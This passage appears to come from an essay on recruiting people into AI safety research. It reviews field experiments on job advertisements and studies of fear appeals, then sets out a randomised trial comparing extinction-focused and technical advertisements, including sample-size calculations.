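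The Behavioral Insights Team's *Behavioral Insights for Building the Police Force of Tomorrow* (2019) reports that 0.21% of people who received no card applied, compared with 0.32% of those whose card asked whether they were ready to serve. The team counted this as no improvement. Cards about the challenge or the career benefits roughly tripled the application rate, with no visible loss in the quality of applicants. Among people of colour, these cards more than quadrupled it.

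When the Behavioral Insights Team asked 1,194 serving officers why they had joined, the top reason was helping people in the community. These officers would have advised the department to emphasize service rather than challenge. Their answers may have been truthful. Police work is obviously a form of public service, so people who find that attractive may apply without a reminder, while a card about the challenge gives others a reason they hadn't considered.

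Asking AI safety researchers what drew them in may therefore be a poor way to design recruitment messages. Even if most of them mention extinction, another warning about it might not bring in many more people like them. After a post with 170 million views, plenty of engineers already know that some researchers expect a catastrophe. Fewer may know that the field has unsolved problems they would enjoy working on, so technical framing may now be the closer equivalent of the challenge card. In 2012, when few people had heard the warning about extinction, that warning could have been the closer equivalent.

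The police trial is a weaker guide to who would do well in research because it counted applications, and a person who applies because of a postcard may not become a good officer. The postcards also brought in only about three to six applicants per 1,000 sent, so a field that needs rare technical skills would have to choose its mailing list carefully.

### Pay leaflets in Uganda

BRAC, a large development organisation, recruits women in Uganda to visit households part-time, give health advice and sell products such as soap and pain relievers. Their earnings vary so much that BRAC could truthfully describe the pay for the same job in very different ways. Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, used this to test how the promise of money affects who applies.

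BRAC showed 4,863 women one of three leaflets. Some learned that they could earn up to 200,000 Ugandan shillings a month (about $59), some that they could earn up to 30,000, and the rest that they would earn at least 7,000. J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda* reports about three applicants per vacancy with the highest figure and two with the lowest. The highest figure attracted more women who had never volunteered in health work, but discouraged those who had.

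The advertised pay also changed what women believed about the work itself. In a separate experiment, about 40% of the comparison group believed that earning money took priority over social goals in the job. The share was seven percentage points higher among women who saw the highest pay figure.

People may draw similar conclusions from an advertisement for AI safety. An engineer who reads that everyone may die could decide that the course is run by campaigners who have already made up their minds. If the advertisement lists technical problems without saying why they matter, she could conclude that companies will solve them anyway, as the data scientist in Finland did after reading "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

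Two years later, women recruited with the highest pay figure were about 14 percentage points more likely to have quit than those recruited with the lowest. The percentages in the J-PAL summary imply that roughly a third of the high-figure group and a fifth of the low-figure group left. The low-figure group also did more checks on pregnant women and new mothers.

Deserranno attributes this to selection, because the most socially motivated women stayed longer and worked better, and the promise of high pay had put them off. But 200,000 shillings was the top of the range, so most women who joined for that sum must have been disappointed. Ashraf and colleagues cite the same dropout figure as an example of what happens when people learn that a job pays less than they expected. If they are right, some of the effect came from the gap between the advertised and actual pay, and telling the women what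 they were likely to earn before they started might have reduced it.

People who enter AI safety could be disappointed if the recruitment message described the job badly. Someone who joined for the technical puzzles may find that her colleagues talk about the end of the world, and someone who joined to prevent it may spend her first three months fixing a data pipeline. If either of them quit, a researcher might attribute it to the kind of person the message attracted rather than to the inaccurate description.

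Promising advancement worked well in Zambia, while promising money worked badly in Uganda, possibly because a career in the health service still involves helping people. Selectors in Zambia also had more applicants to choose from, with over seven per place compared with two or three in Uganda. AI safety fellowships are closer to Zambia's ratio, but their selectors look mainly for skill and may not notice who is likely to leave.

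Changing the recruitment message doesn't always matter. The slides for *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, about a trial of disease surveillance in Sierra Leone, report that recruitment had little effect, while financial incentives and community monitoring made a difference. This fits the view that what happens to people after they join matters more than how they heard about the job.

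### Motives and research output

Research is harder to measure than health visits, so economists who study inventors often count patents. *What Makes Them Tick* (Sauermann and Cohen, 2010) compared what more than 1,700 scientists and engineers with doctorates wanted from their work with how innovative they were, and found that different motives had very different relationships with performance. An earlier version drew on a survey of over 11,000 scientists and engineers. *Motivated to Innovate*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, drew the lesson that employers should look for people who want intellectual challenge and don't care much about job security.

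This finding supports critics of doom framing to the extent that technical messages attract people who like a challenge. But Sauermann and Cohen observed people already in their jobs. A company may give its best inventors the most interesting problems, and those inventors may come to value challenge as a result. Very able people may also both enjoy hard problems and solve more of them, in which case a recruiter who selected only for enjoyment would gain less than the figures suggest.

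*Fire in the Belly* (Sauermann, 2017) compared people at startups with those at established firms, using data on more than 10,000 American research employees. Startup employees cared less about salary and security, cared more about independence, and produced more patents. Their motives, especially their willingness to take risks, accounted for part of the difference. Many safety organisations are small and offer short contracts, so they may attract similar people, who might cope better than most with an insecure job. But someone willing to take career risks can still lie awake worrying about AI.

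Patents are a poor measure of success in alignment. A company patents something to stop competitors from copying it, whereas safety researchers mostly want others to copy what works, so they publish papers and share code. A researcher who shows that a popular safety method fails may have saved her colleagues two years of work, but she has nothing to patent. Patents also don't distinguish between work that makes AI safer and work that makes it more capable.

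Counting results would also miss the drift that Wentworth complains about, because ten clever results on an unimportant problem would count for more than one on an important problem. These studies suggest that people who want a challenge produce more, but not that they choose the problems that matter most. Anyone comparing recruits from two messages would have to judge the importance of their work as well as its quantity.

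### Frightening messages about health

Health campaigners have tested fear appeals for decades. These messages describe the harm people will suffer if they don't take a recommended action, such as getting vaccinated or quitting smoking. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples totalling more than 27,000 people and found that fear appeals worked, with an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. If responses follow a bell curve, the average person who received a fear appeal was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group.

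Fear appeals worked better when they also told people that they could take the recommended action or that it would help. Appeals without that reassurance didn't backfire on average. Messages that depicted a lot of fear were no less effective than those that depicted a moderate amount. These results give a recruiter little reason to worry that a message will fail because it is frightening, but they suggest that she should also tell people what they can do about the danger.

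A nurse can truthfully tell a patient that a tetanus injection will protect him, but a recruiter can't tell an engineer that joining AI safety will save her life, because one more researcher will barely change her own risk. The recruiter also can't promise her a place on a fellowship that rejects 94% of applicants. The recruiter can honestly offer smaller things that most people could do, such as a free course or a weekend project, and explain how each might lead to useful work.

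Fear appeals also worked better for actions that people take once than for those they must repeat. A frightening advertisement might therefore be much better at getting people to apply for a course, which takes an evening, than at producing researchers, who must go back to the same hard problem for years.

Researchers still disagree about whether fear appeals work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute in which opponents say that such messages make people defensive and work only in rare cases. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found stronger effects on attitudes than on intentions. Only one of the reviewed studies measured behaviour, and its participants were no more likely to get a tetanus vaccination after seeing a frightening flipchart than after seeing one without the fear appeal.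 Similarly, people who say a doom video changed their minds may be no more likely to apply for AI safety work.

Even a reliable average effect wouldn't show who responds. Suppose an audience of 100 includes 20 anxious people, and two messages each persuade ten people. If the first message persuades two of the anxious people and the second persuades eight, the messages are equally persuasive, but the second produces a far more anxious group of recruits.

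A few of the older experiments that Tannenbaum and colleagues included separated people by temperament. In a 1954 experiment, fear made the message less persuasive, especially among 51 anxious people (−0.68) compared with 80 calmer ones (−0.14). In a 1970 experiment, fear persuaded calm people (0.30) but not anxious ones (−0.14). Critics of doom framing would predict the opposite. A 1980 experiment fits their view better. Fear persuaded people who tend to dwell on threats (0.44) and put off those who tend to avoid thinking about them (−0.59), but those groups had only 25 and 27 members. None of the three experiments was about changing careers, and the participants didn't choose which message to see. Outside a laboratory, anxious people might click on frightening videos more often, even if each video persuades them less.

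### A trial of course advertisements

An organisation that runs an introductory AI safety course could adapt the Zambian design by writing two advertisements of the same length, with the same sender and application form. One would open with the danger that AI will soon kill everyone, and the other with an unsolved technical problem. The organisers would have to believe what both advertisements said, so they couldn't call extinction likely if they thought the risk was 5%. They could test a milder warning, but they would learn less about doom framing.

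The organisers should decide at random who receives which advertisement. Social media companies often show an advertisement to the people most likely to click on it, so the two versions could reach different audiences even if the organisers split the audience fairly. Emailing computer science students would avoid this problem. But students talk to one another, so it may be better to randomise whole universities, as Ashraf and colleagues did with districts.

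All applicants would receive the same material, covering both the danger and the technical work, before deciding whether to take up a place. The organisers would record who then withdrew, because they may have disliked the difference between the advertisement and the course. The organisers could also ask each participant to divide 50 points among reasons for joining, such as interest in the problems, fear of catastrophe and hope of a job, and to do so again at the end of the course. If the two groups' answers converged, later differences between the groups would be more likely to come from selection.

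The organisers would need to measure three things.

- **Anxiety.** Applicants would fill in a personality questionnaire that has no effect on admission. A frightening advertisement might temporarily change their answers, so the organisers should also pay a few hundred other students to read one of the two advertisements, chosen at random, and fill in the same questionnaire. If those students' scores were the same for both versions, a difference among applicants would reflect who had applied.
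- **Skill.** Everyone would take the same test, and the markers wouldn't know which advertisement each person had seen.
- **Retention.** A year or more later, the organisers would contact everyone they had admitted, including those who had dropped out, and ask whether they were still working or studying in the field.

Researchers should count the applicants of each type as well as calculate percentages, since an advertisement could raise the share of anxious applicants and still increase the number of skilled, calm ones.

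How many applicants they would need depends on the size of the difference they want to detect. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and want an 80% chance of detecting one that is. If p and q are the two shares and m is their average, the number needed in each group is roughly:

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))]² ÷ (p − q)²

A trial needs about 293 people per advertisement to distinguish a rate of 20% from one of 30%. If it measures anxiety among applicants, 293 applicants per advertisement are enough. If it measures retention at a programme that admits 5% of applicants, it needs about 5,900 applicants per advertisement to get 293 who are admitted.

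| Difference to detect | Applicants per advertisement, if everyone is measured | Applicants per advertisement, if only the 5% admitted are measured |
|---|---|---|
| 20% against 40% | 81 | 1,600 |
| 20% against 30% | 293 | 5,900 |
| 20% against 25% | 1,094 | 21,900 |

Randomising by university would require more applicants, because students at the same university tend to be alike. With 20 applicants from each university and a correlation of 0.02 between them, the number needed per advertisement would rise from 293 to about 404, spread across around 21 universities.

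The organisers would also have to send between 47,000 and 92,000 emails per advertisement to get 293 applicants, if people responded at the same rates as they did to the Chattanooga postcards. Emailing only students who had already shown an interest in AI would probably get a higher response rate, but it would leave out people whom only a warning could have interested.

The retention trial would be hard for any single fellowship to run. MATS received 2,203 applications for its summer 2026 round, and MATS would need more than five rounds of that size even if every applicant had come through one of the two advertisements. Several fellowships could run the trial together, because it would need only about 590 people who complete a fellowship, and Żurek expects at least 2,000 people to complete research fellowships in 2026.

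An introductory course could get an answer sooner because it can admit far more of its applicants. Suppose 5% of the participants recruited by one advertisement were working in AI safety two years later, compared with 10% of those recruited by the other. The organisers would need about 434 participants per advertisement to have a good chance of detecting that difference. If they admitted half their applicants, they would need about 870 applicants per advertisement. They could publish the results on anxiety and skill as soon as the applications came in, before they knew who stayed.
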